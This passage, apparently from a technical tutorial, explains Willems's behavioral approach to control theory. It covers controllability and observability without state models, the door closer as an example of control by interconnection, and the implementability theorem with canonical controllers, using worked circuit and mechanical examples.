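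If R has independent rows, n(B) is the highest degree among the determinants of its square blocks of p(B) columns. For the 2-ohm resistor, R = [1, −2], so n(B) = 0 and the resistor has no memory. For w₁' = w₂, R = [ξ, −1] and n(B) = 1. The weight on a spring has n(B) = 2, one for its position and one for its velocity.

The two-branch circuit from the previous section is less obvious. It contains a capacitor and an inductor, each of which stores energy, yet its law V' + V = I' + I gives n(B) = 1. The component laws explain the difference. The capacitor voltage v and the inductor current I₂ obey

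v' = V − v, I₂' = V − I₂,

and V − I = v − I₂. Someone who has access only to the two outer wires is affected by the difference between v and I₂, and one number is enough to record it.

### When the past fixes the future

A behavior is *autonomous* if any two of its trajectories that agree up to some moment also agree forever after. For linear behaviors with constant coefficients, this is equivalent to having no free variables, and also to having a kernel representation with a square R whose determinant is nonzero. In that case p(B) equals the number of variables, and the trajectories form a finite-dimensional space whose dimension is the degree of the determinant.

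The weight without an outside force is autonomous, since the two constants c₁ and c₂ determine everything it will do. The first section also described a weight whose controller imposes u = −4x − 2x'. The laws for the pair (x, u) are now

(ξ² + 3ξ + 2)x − u = 0, (2ξ + 4)x + u = 0,

with ξ standing for d/dt. The determinant is (ξ² + 3ξ + 2) + (2ξ + 4) = ξ² + 5ξ + 6, which is the characteristic polynomial found there by substitution. In the 1997 paper, Willems defined the characteristic polynomial of an autonomous behavior as this determinant, scaled so that its leading coefficient is 1.

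The equivalence between having no free variables and having a finite-dimensional solution space fails for partial differential equations. The temperature of a bar with no heat supply obeys an equation that leaves no variable free, but the solutions form an infinite-dimensional space because the initial temperature can vary from point to point. Zerz reports that the two properties therefore have to be distinguished in the theory for several independent variables, though they coincide when time is the only independent variable.

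### Controllability without a state

Controllability concerns whether a system's past limits what it can eventually do. Under Kalman's definition, which applies to state models, a system x' = f(x, u) is controllable if, for any two states a and b, some input takes it from a to b in finite time. For a linear model x' = Ax + Bu with n state variables, this holds exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

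The result of Kalman's controllability test depends on which state the modeler chose. With the single state variable x₁ = y, the system y' = u has the model x₁' = u, which passes the test. If the modeler adds a second state variable with x₂' = −x₂ that has no effect on y, the model fails because no input influences x₂. Yet it still allows exactly the same pairs (u, y). A failed test can therefore mean that the input has too little influence on the system, or merely that the modeler picked an inefficient state. Willems objected that a definition should not confuse these two reasons.

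His own definition uses only trajectories. A time-invariant behavior is *controllable* if, for any two allowed trajectories a and b, there are a delay T ≥ 0 and an allowed trajectory w such that

w(t) = a(t) for t < 0, and w(t) = b(t − T) for t ≥ T.

The trajectory w has the past of a and, after a transition, the future of b. During the transition, w can do anything that obeys the system's laws. According to Zerz, a single delay works for all pairs of trajectories in a controllable linear behavior. This delay can be arbitrarily short in continuous time, but not in discrete time.

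Controllable behaviors lie between two extremes. The past of a free variable, taken alone, does not restrict its future, while in an autonomous behavior the past determines the future entirely. In a controllable behavior the past still affects the future, but its influence can always be removed. An autonomous behavior cannot be controllable unless its only trajectory is zero.

For linear systems, Willems's definition of controllability agrees with Kalman's when the state variables are among the variables that the model describes. When the state is only a device for writing the equations, Willems's definition does not depend on it.

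### A test, and two examples

For linear behaviors with constant coefficients, three statements are equivalent:

- B is controllable.
- R(λ) has the same rank for every complex number λ.
- B is the image of a differential operator. This means that there is a polynomial matrix M such that B consists of all w = M(d/dt)ℓ, where ℓ may be any smooth function.

The rank condition comes from exponentials. A trajectory e^(λt)a, with a constant vector a, obeys the laws exactly when R(λ)a = 0. For almost every λ, the number of independent vectors a that satisfy this equation is the number of inputs. If the rank of R(λ) drops at some λ, there is an additional exponential that the inputs do not account for and that cannot be started or stopped.

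The *image representation* in the third statement shows why the system is controllable. Because ℓ is unrestricted, we can take one ℓ that produces the desired past and another that produces the desired future, and join them with any smooth curve. Applying M(d/dt) to the joined function gives an allowed trajectory with the desired past and future. The converse takes more algebra. If the rank never drops, reversible combinations of the variables turn the laws into equations that set some of the new variables to zero and leave the rest unrestricted. The unrestricted variables can serve as ℓ.

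For w₁' = w₂, the matrix is R(λ) = [λ, −1]. Its second entry is never zero, so the rank is always 1 and the behavior is controllable. An image representation is w₁ = ℓ, w₂ = ℓ'. Suppose that w₁ is the position of a cart and w₂ its velocity, and that the cart has been standing at 0 and should stand at 5 from time 1 onward. The transition

w₁ = 5(3t² − 2t³), w₂ = 30t(1 − t)

starts and ends at rest, with a top velocity of 7.5. (A curve that is also smooth at both ends takes a longer formula.) Halving the transition time doubles the velocity. The law permits this however short the time becomes, but a real cart has a motor with limits, which this model leaves out.

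For w₁' + w₁ = w₂' + w₂, the matrix is R(λ) = [λ + 1, −(λ + 1)]. Its rank is 1 except at λ = −1, where both entries are zero. The difference d = w₁ − w₂ obeys d' = −d, so it decays as e^(−t) whatever anyone does to the two variables. If d is nonzero at time 0, it never reaches zero, so that past cannot be joined to a future in which w₁ = w₂, however long the delay.

If w₁ is V and w₂ is I, this is the law of the two-branch circuit. The capacitor voltage and the inductor current respond to V at the same rate, so no source connected to the outer wires can change how their difference decays. The European Embedded Control Institute's *Controllability* (2010), a later lecture in the same course, states that such a circuit is uncontrollable only if its two branches have equal time constants and equal resistances. Changing either resistance slightly makes the circuit controllable, so the example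 might seem a mere coincidence.

However, standard methods of circuit design can produce uncontrollable networks. In *Controllability of Linear Passive Network Behaviors*, Hughes and Smith give the example of the Bott–Duffin procedure, a classical method that uses resistors, inductors and capacitors to build a circuit with a prescribed relation between voltage and current. The resulting networks have uncontrollable behaviors at their outer terminals. Hughes and Smith also prove that this cannot happen in a network with only two of the three component types.

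Physicists call image representations potentials. For fields in space and time, controllability means that solutions can be patched together: given two allowed solutions and two separate regions, some allowed solution matches the first in one region and the second in the other. According to Willems, who credits the result to Pillai and Shankar (1999), controllability is still equivalent to having an image representation. Maxwell's equations are controllable in this sense, and the scalar and vector potentials give their image representation. Zerz notes, however, that with several independent variables the rank test corresponds to a property stronger than controllability.

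### The controllable part

An uncontrollable behavior still contains controllable ones. The largest of these is its *controllable part*. To find it, factor R as FR', where F is square and the rank of R'(λ) never drops. The controllable part then has the law R'(d/dt)w = 0. In the second example,

[ξ + 1, −(ξ + 1)] = (ξ + 1)[1, −1],

so the controllable part is w₁ = w₂. For the circuit this is V = I, the law of a 1-ohm resistor.

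Every trajectory is the sum of one from the controllable part and one from an autonomous behavior. The controllable part is unique, but the autonomous behavior can be chosen in different ways. In the example, the autonomous term can be entirely in w₁, as (ce^(−t), 0), or entirely in w₂, as (0, ce^(−t)). The exponent is −1 in either case because the factor F determines it.

Control theorists had long debated what it means when the polynomials p and q in p(d/dt)y = q(d/dt)u have a common factor, which cancels in the transfer function q/p. According to the 2010 lecture, the system is uncontrollable exactly when there is such a factor. Two systems have the same transfer function if and only if they have the same controllable part. The circuit's transfer function is (s + 1)/(s + 1) = 1, the same as the resistor's, so it does not show the decaying difference.

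Losing such a term can hide an instability. The law w₁' − w₁ = w₂' − w₂ also has the transfer function 1, but the difference between its variables grows as e^t unless it is zero. An engineer who looked only at the transfer function would mistake this system for a harmless resistor, which is why Willems told his students to be careful when judging stability.

### Stabilizability

A system that is not controllable can still be useful if the part that cannot be influenced dies out by itself. A behavior is *stabilizable* if every allowed past has some allowed continuation that goes to zero. It is *stable* if every trajectory goes to zero. A stable behavior is autonomous, because a free variable could keep growing. In *Controllability & Observability in a New Perspective*, Willems (2007) tests stabilizability by checking whether the rank of R(λ) is the same for all λ whose real part is zero or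 positive. The law w₁' + w₁ = w₂' + w₂ passes because the rank drops only at λ = −1, but w₁' − w₁ = w₂' − w₂ fails because the rank drops at λ = 1.

Hughes and Smith prove that every network of resistors, inductors and capacitors is stabilizable at its outer terminals, though the full behavior, which includes the voltages and currents inside, need not be. For example, two ideal 1-henry inductors connected in parallel have the same voltage V, so their currents obey I₁' = V and I₂' = V, and I₁ − I₂ stays constant. A current circulating between the inductors therefore never dies out, and no outside source can remove it. At the outer terminals, however, the total current I obeys only I' = 2V, and this behavior is controllable.

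### Deducing one variable from another

The circulating current is also undetectable from the outside. In classical control theory, *observability* means that someone who knows the inputs and outputs can deduce the state. Willems extended the idea to any division of the variables into those observed and those to be deduced. A variable w₂ is observable from w₁ if any two allowed trajectories with the same w₁ also have the same w₂. The deduction may use the system's laws as well as the observations.

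In the cart example, where w₁' = w₂, the velocity w₂ is observable from the position w₁ because differentiating the position gives the velocity. The position is not observable from the velocity, since two carts that start a meter apart can have the same velocity at every moment. For linear behaviors in general, w₂ is observable from w₁ exactly when the laws imply an equation w₂ = F(d/dt)w₁ for some polynomial matrix F.

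Often an estimate that becomes accurate over time is good enough. A variable is *detectable* if any two values of it that are compatible with the same observations approach each other as time passes. In the two-branch circuit, V is detectable from I but not observable. Two voltages compatible with the same current can differ only by a term ce^(−t), so the estimate V = I becomes more accurate over time. The current circulating in the inductors is not even detectable from their outer voltage and current. These are the same whether the circulating current is 0 or 10 amps, and the 10-amp difference never shrinks.

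## What does it mean to control a system by connecting another one to it?

In the behavioral approach, a controller is another system with its own laws. Connecting it to the plant makes the variables they share obey both sets of laws, and control means choosing the controller's laws well. Willems proposed this definition in 1997 as an alternative to what he called intelligent control.

In the intelligent-control view, the core of the subject is the controller's algorithm, which combines feedback with *identification* (estimating a model of the plant from data) and *adaptation* (adjusting the rule as the plant changes). Willems thought that engineers had seen their field this way since James Watt's steam-engine regulator, through Black's amplifier and Wiener's cybernetics. He found the idea deep and appealing, and expected it to become more influential as processors became cheaper. But he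 didn't think it covered all of control. An ordinary door closer lacks all three features of intelligent control described in the first section: a clear difference in role between plant and controller, a reluctance to differentiate measurements, and the freedom to connect the controller at any moment.

### The door closer

A door closer contains a spring, which pulls the door shut, and a damper, which keeps it from slamming. Its moving parts also have some mass. Let θ be the angle by which the door is open, Fc the force that the closer exerts on the door, and Fe the force of anyone pushing it. If we neglect friction in the hinges, the laws of the door and the closer are

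M'θ'' = Fc + Fe,
M''θ'' + Dθ' + Kθ = −Fc.

Here M' and M'' are the masses of the door and the closer, D is the strength of the damper and K the stiffness of the spring. (Because θ is an angle, these "masses" and "forces" are strictly moments of inertia and torques.) Adding the two equations eliminates Fc:

(M' + M'')θ'' + Dθ' + Kθ = Fe.

The designer can choose any positive values for M'', D and K. The door should close quickly, hardly swing past the closed position, and not take too much effort to open. Willems recommended a light mechanism, a fairly strong spring and slightly less than *critical damping*, the least damping that prevents any overshoot when someone lets go of the open door.

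For example, a heavy door might have M' = 18 and its closer M'' = 2, K = 80 and D = 72, with time in seconds and angles in radians. When nobody pushes, the door obeys 20θ'' + 72θ' + 80θ = 0, with poles at about −1.8 ± 0.87i. The damping ratio is 72/80 = 0.9, since critical damping would require D = 80. If someone lets go of the door at 1 radian (57 degrees), the angle falls to 0.37 after one second and 0.05 after two. The door overshoots by 0.15 percent of the starting angle, which is less than a tenth of a degree. With half the damping, it would overshoot by about a fifth of the starting angle.

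Holding the door open at 1 radian takes a steady push of 80. With K = 20 and D = 36, the push would drop to 20 and the damping ratio would still be 0.9, but the door would take twice as long to close. Such trade-offs are routine in control design, and Willems considered the door closer a perfect elementary example.

### How the three features fail

To fit the closer into the standard diagram, we have to call the angle a measurement y and the closer's force a control input u. The control law is then

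u = −2y'' − 72y' − 80y.

This controller differentiates its measurement twice, which control students are taught to avoid. Suppose an electronic version used a sensor whose reading had a ripple of 0.001 radians at 100 radians per second (16 cycles per second). The ripple alone would make the motor push back and forth with a force of about 21. At ten times that frequency, the force would be about 2,000. The mechanical closer avoids this problem because it doesn't measure anything. Its arm is fixed to the door, so both have the same θ, and the term −2θ'' is the inertia of the arm.

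An installer also cannot connect the closer at just any moment. The door and the closer each have two state variables, angle and speed, but the combined system has only two, so their angles and speeds must match at the moment of attachment. Installers ensure this by mounting the closer when the door is shut and still and the spring is relaxed. If someone clamped a motionless closer to the door as it swung through the closed position at 1 radian per second, the momentum of a mass of 18 would now be shared by a mass of 20, so the speed would have to drop instantly to 0.9, which no finite force can achieve. There is also no default value to fall back on, so if a screw comes loose, somebody has to line up the parts again.

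Willems cared most about the difference in roles. The door and the closer's arm both move when someone pushes them, so physically each part turns force into motion. But the feedback diagram needs a controller that takes the angle as input and produces the force as output. The force then has to be a cause in one mechanism and an effect in the other, as with the two welded masses, although both mechanisms play the same physical role. The equation for the combined system contains only the sum M' + M'' = 20, so it does not show which part is which, and a door of 15 with a closer of 5 would move in exactly the same way.

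A standard stability test wrongly implies that a door closer does not stabilize the door. The textbook test adds a disturbance to each signal that passes between plant and controller, and requires that small disturbances have small effects. With a door closer, a small jump in the measured angle would require an infinite force. In lecture slides from 2005, Willems pointed out that such controllers do not stabilize anything by this standard, because the number of states in the combined system is not the sum of the numbers of states in its parts.

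Control engineers can still analyze the door closer with ordinary control theory if they count its moving parts as part of the door. The plant then becomes 20θ'' = u + Fe, and the controller is only the spring and the damper, with u = −80θ − 72θ'. If the speed counts as a measurement too, this controller differentiates nothing, has no memory and can start at any moment. But the boundary between plant and controller is no longer where the two devices meet, and the plant changes whenever the designer picks a heavier or lighter closer. The example is therefore an objection to the diagram as a picture of the physical parts, and much less to the calculations that engineers base on it.

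The 2005 slides list dampers, heat fins, pressure valves and ship stabilizers as other controllers that, like door closers, have no sensors or actuators. They also list surfaces that control turbulence, such as those of golf balls and bicycle helmets. Willems joked that control engineers were the only people who didn't call this control. In *Control as Interconnection*, Belur, Julius and Willems (2003) treat a transmission line as the plant and add a resistor at its end. Willems did not even consider Black's feedback amplifier a good example of feedback, because its one-way device passes the signal forward and not back.

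### Control as a choice among systems

The 1997 definition starts with a plant and a family of *admissible controllers*, the systems a designer is allowed to connect to it. Willems divided control theory into three problems: describing the admissible controllers, describing the properties the controlled system should have, and finding an admissible controller whose interconnection with the plant has those properties. If the controller has access to all variables, the controlled behavior is the intersection of the plant's and the controller's behaviors. Usually the controller has access only to some *control variables*, and it restricts the others through the plant's laws.

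For the door, the control variables are θ and Fc. Without the closer, every smooth motion θ is possible even with Fe = 0, because some force Fc produces it. With the closer attached and Fe = 0, only a two-dimensional family of motions remains, one for each starting angle and speed, and all of them die out. The proportional thermostat from the first section fits the same definition. It adds the law h = 2 − 0.8x to the law of the room, and happens to do so with a sensor and a motor.

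Intelligent control then corresponds to one admissible family, the processors that turn sensor readings into actuator commands. Another family consists of devices that engineers call *passive*, which can store and absorb energy but cannot generate it. Willems declined to call his whole approach "passive control" because a controller in his sense may have a power supply. He also asked which systems passive controllers can stabilize, and thought the question had considerable practical importance.

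There is now a large literature on designs of this type. *Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (2026) describes "control by interconnection", in which a passive controller exchanges energy with a passive plant, and the designer chooses the controller so that the stored energy has the desired shape. The door closer shows how this works. The door alone has the energy 9(θ')², which does not depend on the angle, so no position is special. With the closer attached, the energy is

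10(θ')² + 40θ²,

which is lowest when the door is closed and at rest. When nobody pushes, the damper removes energy at the rate 72(θ')², so the door loses energy as long as it moves. The 2026 introduction recommends viewing such controllers as physical devices that exchange energy, in preference to the usual signal-processing view. Its equations nevertheless have inputs and outputs, and it joins plant and controller in a negative feedback loop. The physical picture has caught on in this field without driving out the arrows.

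Willems's own definition is also still in use. *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems* (2026) applies it to systems whose laws are linear except for constant terms, like the 12-volt battery with V = 12 − I.

### Any poles at all

The definition puts no limit on the family of admissible controllers. Willems first considered the family containing every linear system with constant coefficients, and gave the controller access to all the plant's variables. In this case, if the plant is not autonomous, then for every polynomial with leading coefficient 1, some controller makes it the characteristic polynomial of the combined system. A designer can therefore place the poles anywhere, even if the plant is neither controllable nor stabilizable. Willems remarked that this result "goes against the grain" and "invites protest".

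The law w₁' − w₁ = w₂' − w₂ from the previous section is a good test, because nothing can stop the growth of a nonzero difference d = w₁ − w₂. Yet the theorem promises a controller that yields, say, the characteristic polynomial ξ + 2. One such controller has the laws

w₁ = w₂, w₁' + 2w₁ = 0.

The trajectories that satisfy both these laws and the plant's are w₁ = w₂ = ce^(−2t), which all decay to zero. But the controller achieves this by requiring the difference d to be zero, not by stopping a nonzero d from growing. If d were 0.1 when the controller was connected, no future trajectory would satisfy both systems.

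The general proof works the same way. A reversible change of variables separates the plant's variables into those with laws of their own, like d, and those that are free. If the plant is not autonomous, at least one variable v is free. The controller sets all the others to zero and imposes r(d/dt)v = 0, where r is the desired polynomial. If only stability is required, the controller can set v to zero too, so that its only law is w = 0. This works for every plant because the zero trajectory belongs to every linear behavior. For the door, it would mean θ = Fc = Fe = 0, so the controller would also have to stop people from pushing.

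A controller has less freedom when the plant is autonomous. It can only remove trajectories, so it cannot introduce an exponential that the plant does not already allow. The weight on a spring with no outside force has the characteristic polynomial (ξ + 1)(ξ + 2), so a controller can obtain only its factors: 1, ξ + 1, ξ + 2 and the whole product.

Is w = 0 a control law at all? Willems did not want to dismiss it out of hand. Circuit theorists know of a device called a *nullator*, whose voltage and current are both always zero, and it can be built from active components. His mechanical example is a rod with a mass at its upper end, which someone balances upright as one would balance a stick on a hand. For a rod about a meter long, the sideways positions of the mass (x) and of the base (b) obey, near the upright position,

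x'' = 10(x − b).

Nailing down both ends stabilizes the rod by imposing x = 0 and b = 0. Willems called this "a harsh measure". A gentler controller moves the base according to b = 1.2x + 0.3x', so that the hand moves a little further than the mass has. The result is x'' + 3x' + 2x = 0, with poles −1 and −2. This controller's single equation and the plant's are enough to determine the two variables, so nailing down both ends adds one more equation than necessary.

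The 1997 paper left open whether designers should accept controllers that impose more independent laws than the plant has free variables. A year later, Willems allowed only controllers that leave the disturbances free, which rules out w = 0 for the door. He proved that, under this restriction, poles can be placed at will if the variables to be controlled are controllable when the disturbances are zero and observable from the control variables. The restriction thus brings back controllability and observability, two familiar conditions from control theory. They are closely tied to *regular* interconnection, covered in a later section, in which the controller's equations are independent of the plant's.

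### What Willems kept

In 2002 Willems called feedback from sensors to actuators a very important special case of control, and he insisted that a framework can often be suitable even if it isn't always. But he objected that the special case had become the definition of the subject.

The door closer example is also a fairly good reply to one reason he gave for control theorists' resistance, that starting from a division into inputs and outputs seems to lose nothing. Two systems can each have a suitable division without the two divisions fitting together. The door and the closer each have a proper division, but in both cases the angle is the output. In a feedback loop, the angle must be the output of one part and the input of the other, so at least one part must have a division that is not proper.

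Willems also kept the distinction between plant and controller, but on a different basis. He held that it is justified only from an "evolutionary" point of view, meaning that it becomes clear once we know how the combined system came about and what purpose it serves. For example, someone hung a door to fill a doorway, and someone later added a mechanism to make the door close by itself. This history, which does not appear in the equation 20θ'' + 72θ' + 80θ = Fe, makes the door the plant and the mechanism the controller.

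The intersection of two behaviors is the same in either order, but the design problem is still asymmetric because it holds the plant fixed and lets the controller vary over the admissible family. A locksmith fitting a door to an existing closer would have the same pair of equations with the roles reversed.

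## Which behaviors can a controller bring about?

For a given plant, a designer can choose a controller to achieve some controlled behaviors but not others. Which ones are achievable depends largely on which of the plant's variables serve as control variables. *Synthesis of Dissipative Systems Using Quadratic Differential Forms* (Willems and Trentelman, 2002) distinguishes the control variables c from the variables w that the designer wants to control. A variable can belong to both groups. In *partial control*, the controller has direct access only to c.

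Suppose a motorized cart carries a cup of hot coffee along a track. Let w₁ be the cart's position, w₂ the number of degrees by which the coffee is warmer than the air, and u the speed that the motor gives the cart. In suitable units,

w₁' = u, w₂' = −w₂.

The designer cares about w = (w₁, w₂), and for now the controller connects only to the motor, so c = u. Four behaviors matter here:

- The *full plant behavior* contains all joint trajectories (w, c) that the plant's laws allow.
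- P, the behavior of w before control, contains every w that the plant allows together with some c. Here w₁ can follow any smooth path, because some speed u produces it, but w₂ must decay as e^(−t).
- N, the *hidden behavior*, contains every w that the plant allows together with c = 0. With the motor at rest, the cart stands still at any position while the coffee cools.
- K, the *controlled behavior*, contains every w that the plant allows together with some c that the controller also allows.

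A behavior is *implementable* if some controller produces it as K.

### The implementability theorem

For linear differential equations with constant coefficients, Willems and Trentelman give a short answer to the question of which behaviors are implementable. A linear behavior K is implementable by a linear controller if and only if

N ⊆ K ⊆ P.

Willems first published the result in 1999. The upper bound holds because a controller only removes trajectories. The lower bound is less obvious, but the proof of both is short.

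Suppose a linear controller produces K. Every w in K occurs together with some c, so K ⊆ P. The controller's behavior contains c = 0, because a linear behavior contains all multiples of its trajectories, including the zero multiple. Every w in N is compatible with c = 0, so N ⊆ K.

Now suppose that N ⊆ K ⊆ P, and let the controller allow exactly those c that can occur together with at least one trajectory in K. This controller keeps all of K. Every w in K is also in P, so it can occur together with some c, and the controller allows that c because w is in K.

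The controller also allows only trajectories w that are in K. Suppose the plant allows (w, c) and the controller allows c. Then the plant also allows (v, c) for some v in K. Since the plant is linear, it allows the difference (w − v, 0). So w − v is in N, and therefore in K. Since K is linear, w = v + (w − v) is in K too. The elimination theorem guarantees that linear differential equations in c describe this controller.

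The proof uses the linearity of the controller, the plant and K in turn. The controller's linearity is needed because the nonlinear law u = 1, for example, excludes the trajectory in which the cart stands still, which N contains. But such a law only shifts the hidden trajectories, without reducing their variety. The cart now follows a + t for an arbitrary a, so the controller has no more influence than before on where the cart starts.

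### What a sensor changes

Suppose the designer wants the cart to return to 0 according to w₁' = −2w₁. This is impossible with c = u, because the controller is connected only to the motor and has no access to the cart's position. N contains the constant trajectory w₁ = 5, which does not satisfy w₁' = −2w₁. The control law u' = −2u slows the cart down, since it yields w₁ = a + be^(−2t), but the cart can come to rest at any position a.

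Adding a position sensor changes the control variables to c = (u, w₁). Setting both to zero now holds the cart at 0, so N contains only trajectories in which the coffee cools while the cart stays there. The desired behavior contains this N, and the controller u = −2w₁ produces the desired behavior. The sensor does not change P, because it only measures a variable the plant already had.

Neither controller can force w₂ = 0, because in both cases N contains w₂ = be^(−t) for every b. Adding a thermometer has a curious effect:

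| Control variables | Hidden behavior N | Is w₁' = −2w₁ implementable? | Is w₂ = 0 implementable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | w₁ constant, w₂ = be^(−t) | No | No |
| u, w₁ | w₁ = 0, w₂ = be^(−t) | Yes | No |
| u, w₁, w₂ | Only zero | Yes | Yes |

The last entry is "yes", even though a thermometer does not cool coffee, because a controller with the law w₂ = 0 excludes every trajectory on which the coffee was ever warm. A controller in the previous section removed an unstable difference in the same way, by requiring it to be zero. The theorem therefore determines which sets of trajectories a controller's laws can pick out, but not whether a device can impose those laws on a plant that is already running. *Regularity*, the requirement that the controller's equations be independent of the plant's, rules out this use of the thermometer.

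Belur and Trentelman (2002), in *Stabilization, Pole Placement, and Regular Implementability*, explain that N is called hidden because the controller has access only to c. They add that the variables w are observable from c exactly when N contains only zero, and detectable exactly when N is stable. With the position sensor alone, for example, w is detectable but not observable, because the coffee's temperature is unknown at first but is sure to approach air temperature.

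Willems and Trentelman conclude that N must meet the design specifications before design begins, because every trajectory in N remains possible under any linear controller. If the second law were w₂' = w₂, w₂ would grow, and no controller connected only to u and w₁ could stabilize the plant. Stabilizing it would require another sensor or actuator.

### From a desired behavior to a controller

The original proof works with equations and gives a recipe for the controller. Write the plant's laws as R(d/dt)w = M(d/dt)c. The hidden behavior then has the laws R(d/dt)w = 0. If K contains N, the laws of K must follow from these, so they have the form F(d/dt)R(d/dt)w = 0 for some polynomial matrix F. The controller with the laws

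F(d/dt)M(d/dt)c = 0

produces K, provided that K ⊆ P. In other words, the designer combines the plant's equations so that their left sides give the desired law, and the same combination of the right sides gives the controller.

We can use the recipe to derive the door closer from the previous section. The door had a mass of 18, and the aim was 20θ'' + 72θ' + 80θ = Fe. The controlled variables are the door's angle θ and the outside push Fe. The control variables are the closer's force Fc and the angle of its arm, which we call φ. The plant's laws are

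18θ'' − Fe = Fc, θ = φ.

To get the desired law, add 2θ'' + 72θ' + 80θ to the left side of the first equation. The second equation supplies the matching terms in φ for the right side, and the controller is

Fc + 2φ'' + 72φ' + 80φ = 0,

which is exactly the law of the closer, with its mass of 2, its damper and its spring. A designer who wanted the door to behave as if its mass were 15 would get the term −3φ'' instead. No combination of springs, dampers and weights has a negative mass, but the theorem still counts this controller because it places no limit on the hardware.

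Willems and Trentelman used the theorem to restate a standard design problem, *H∞ control*, without mentioning a controller. In one version, the total energy of the plant's response must never exceed the total energy of the disturbances. The designer must find a behavior K between N and P that satisfies this inequality and leaves the disturbances free. They proved that, for controllable behaviors, such a K exists exactly when N satisfies an energy condition, P satisfies a complementary one, and a third inequality links the two. The designer can work out the controller afterward. Willems and Trentelman left the question of whether it can take the form of a feedback processor to the second part of the paper.

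### The canonical controller

The controller in the proof above allows every c that can occur together with a desired trajectory. Arjan van der Schaft of the University of Twente had proposed it for systems in general, and it became known as the *canonical controller*. *The Canonical Controller and Its Regularity*, by Willems, Julius and colleagues, describes how to build it from a second copy of the plant. The desired behavior D is attached to the copy's controlled variables, and the copy's control variables are connected to those of the real plant.

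For the cart with a position sensor, let v₁ and v₂ be the copy's position and temperature. The copy obeys v₁' = u, v₁ = w₁ and v₂' = −v₂, and the desired behavior adds v₁' = −2v₁. Eliminating v leaves two laws for the controller:

w₁' = u, u = −2w₁.

Without the sensor, the copy's only link to the real cart is u. Eliminating v then gives u' = −2u, the controller that stops the cart at an arbitrary place. This is the best one can expect when D is not implementable. Julius, Willems and colleagues (2005), in *The canonical controllers and regular interconnection*, prove that for linear systems the canonical controller always produces

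K = N + (D ∩ P),

the smallest implementable behavior that contains all the desired trajectories the plant allows. In the example, this sum consists of constant positions plus multiples of e^(−2t), with the coffee cooling as before. If D is implementable, the formula gives D itself. An engineer can therefore test whether any linear controller would work by checking this one.

Several of these papers connect the copy of the plant with the *internal model principle*, a 1970s result by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham that a controller must contain a model of the signals it has to cope with. Willems and colleagues regard the canonical controller as the purest example of using an internal model, since it passes the specification backward through a model of the plant to the control variables. Shankar (2020), in *The Canonical Controller for Distributed Systems*, makes a similar but more limited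 comparison, saying that the controller has enough information about the plant built into it. However, a controller can succeed without a copy of its plant. The single law u = −2w₁ also works, and it contains no model of how the cart moves.

A drawback of the canonical controller is that its interconnection with the plant may not be regular. For the cart it is not, because the controller's law w₁' = u repeats a law of the plant. Julius and colleagues call the canonical controller *maximally irregular*, because it is regular only if every other controller that produces the same behavior is regular too. They prove that whether it is regular depends only on the plant, which must leave all the control variables free. The cart's control variables are not free, because its laws tie its speed to its measured position. For the door, any motion φ can occur together with any force Fc, because a suitable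 push Fe supplies the remaining force. The canonical controller for the door is therefore regular, and eliminating the copy's variables gives the door closer again.

The repeated law w₁' = u makes the canonical controller irregular but no stricter, because the plant already excludes everything that the law excludes. *Achievable behavior by composition* (van der Schaft and Julius, 2002) shows that the canonical controller is the least restrictive one. Whenever it produces D, it allows every control trajectory that can occur when another controller produces D. But repeating the plant's laws is bad engineering, because the plant and controller must then agree exactly. Willems and colleagues also worried about the number of states that the copy adds, but they thought freedom of the control variables was not a very restrictive condition. For instance, if the cart's sensor reads w₁ + e with an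 arbitrary error e, the reading no longer has to match the speed, and the canonical controller becomes regular.

### When the plant is not linear

The definition of the canonical controller uses only sets, so it makes sense for any plant. *Achievable behavior of general systems* (van der Schaft, 2003) and van der Schaft's 2002 paper with Julius generalize the two bounds. A desired behavior D is implementable if it lies in P and if, whenever the same c can accompany two trajectories, D contains both or neither. For linear behaviors, the second condition says that D contains N. The two conditions are sufficient for every plant but necessary only for some.

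They are necessary if the plant has the *homogeneity property*. This means that if two controlled trajectories can share one control trajectory, they share all of them. Formally, if the plant allows (w, c), (w, c*) and (w*, c), it must also allow (w*, c*). Every linear plant has this property, because

(w*, c*) = (w*, c) + (w, c*) − (w, c).

A heater with two settings shows how the canonical controller can fail without homogeneity. On the high setting the room is always warm, while on the low setting it may be warm or cold. The designer wants a warm room. Both settings are compatible with a warm room, so the canonical controller allows both, and the room may be cold. A controller that allows only the high setting works. This example has the same structure as a small counterexample by van der Schaft and Julius. The plant lacks homogeneity because the low setting allows both "warm" and "cold",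 but the high setting allows only "warm".

Willems and colleagues therefore consider a second, stricter canonical controller. It allows a control trajectory only if at least one plant trajectory can occur with it and *every* such plant trajectory is in D. This controller selects the high setting. Julius and colleagues prove that it produces the largest implementable behavior contained in D, whether or not the plant is homogeneous, so it produces D whenever any controller can. For linear plants, the two canonical controllers are the same if N ⊆ D. Otherwise, the stricter one allows no trajectories.

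van der Schaft and Julius also apply the theory to systems whose trajectories are strings of events. In their example, a car drives through a grid of streets. If the controller is the driver, who chooses a direction at every crossing, each sequence of choices fixes the route, so any set of possible routes is implementable. If the controller consists of road signs at crossings where both coordinates are even, a car can drive along the first street from one end to the other without meeting a sign. No arrangement of signs can exclude that route. The authors compare their two conditions with the controllability and observability conditions of *supervisory control*, an existing theory for such systems.

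They also note that this generality has a limit, since a controller defined as a set of trajectories may be impossible to build, and even a buildable one may not connect properly to the plant. For linear systems, the elimination theorem at least guarantees that differential equations can describe the set. Nonlinear systems have no such guarantee, and Willems and Trentelman called extending their results to nonlinear systems a grand challenge.

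### Fields, constant terms and contracts

Partial differential equations proved easier to handle. Shankar extends the theorem to linear ones with constant coefficients and applies it to Maxwell's equations. The controlled variables are the electric field E and the magnetic field B, and the control variables are the charge and current densities. P consists of all fields that satisfy div B = 0 and Faraday's law of induction, the two laws that don't involve charge or current. N consists of the fields possible in a vacuum, such as light waves. A behavior is implementable if it contains N, is contained in P, and is described by linear partial differential equations with constant coefficients. For example, setting the charge density to zero adds the law div E = 0 to the laws of P.

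An exact condition for systems with constant terms in their laws came only in April 2026, in *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems*, which works in discrete time. Such a plant may not allow c = 0, so the usual definition of N fails. The paper instead uses the differences between controlled trajectories that can occur with the same c. If w is in K, then w plus any of these differences must also be in K.

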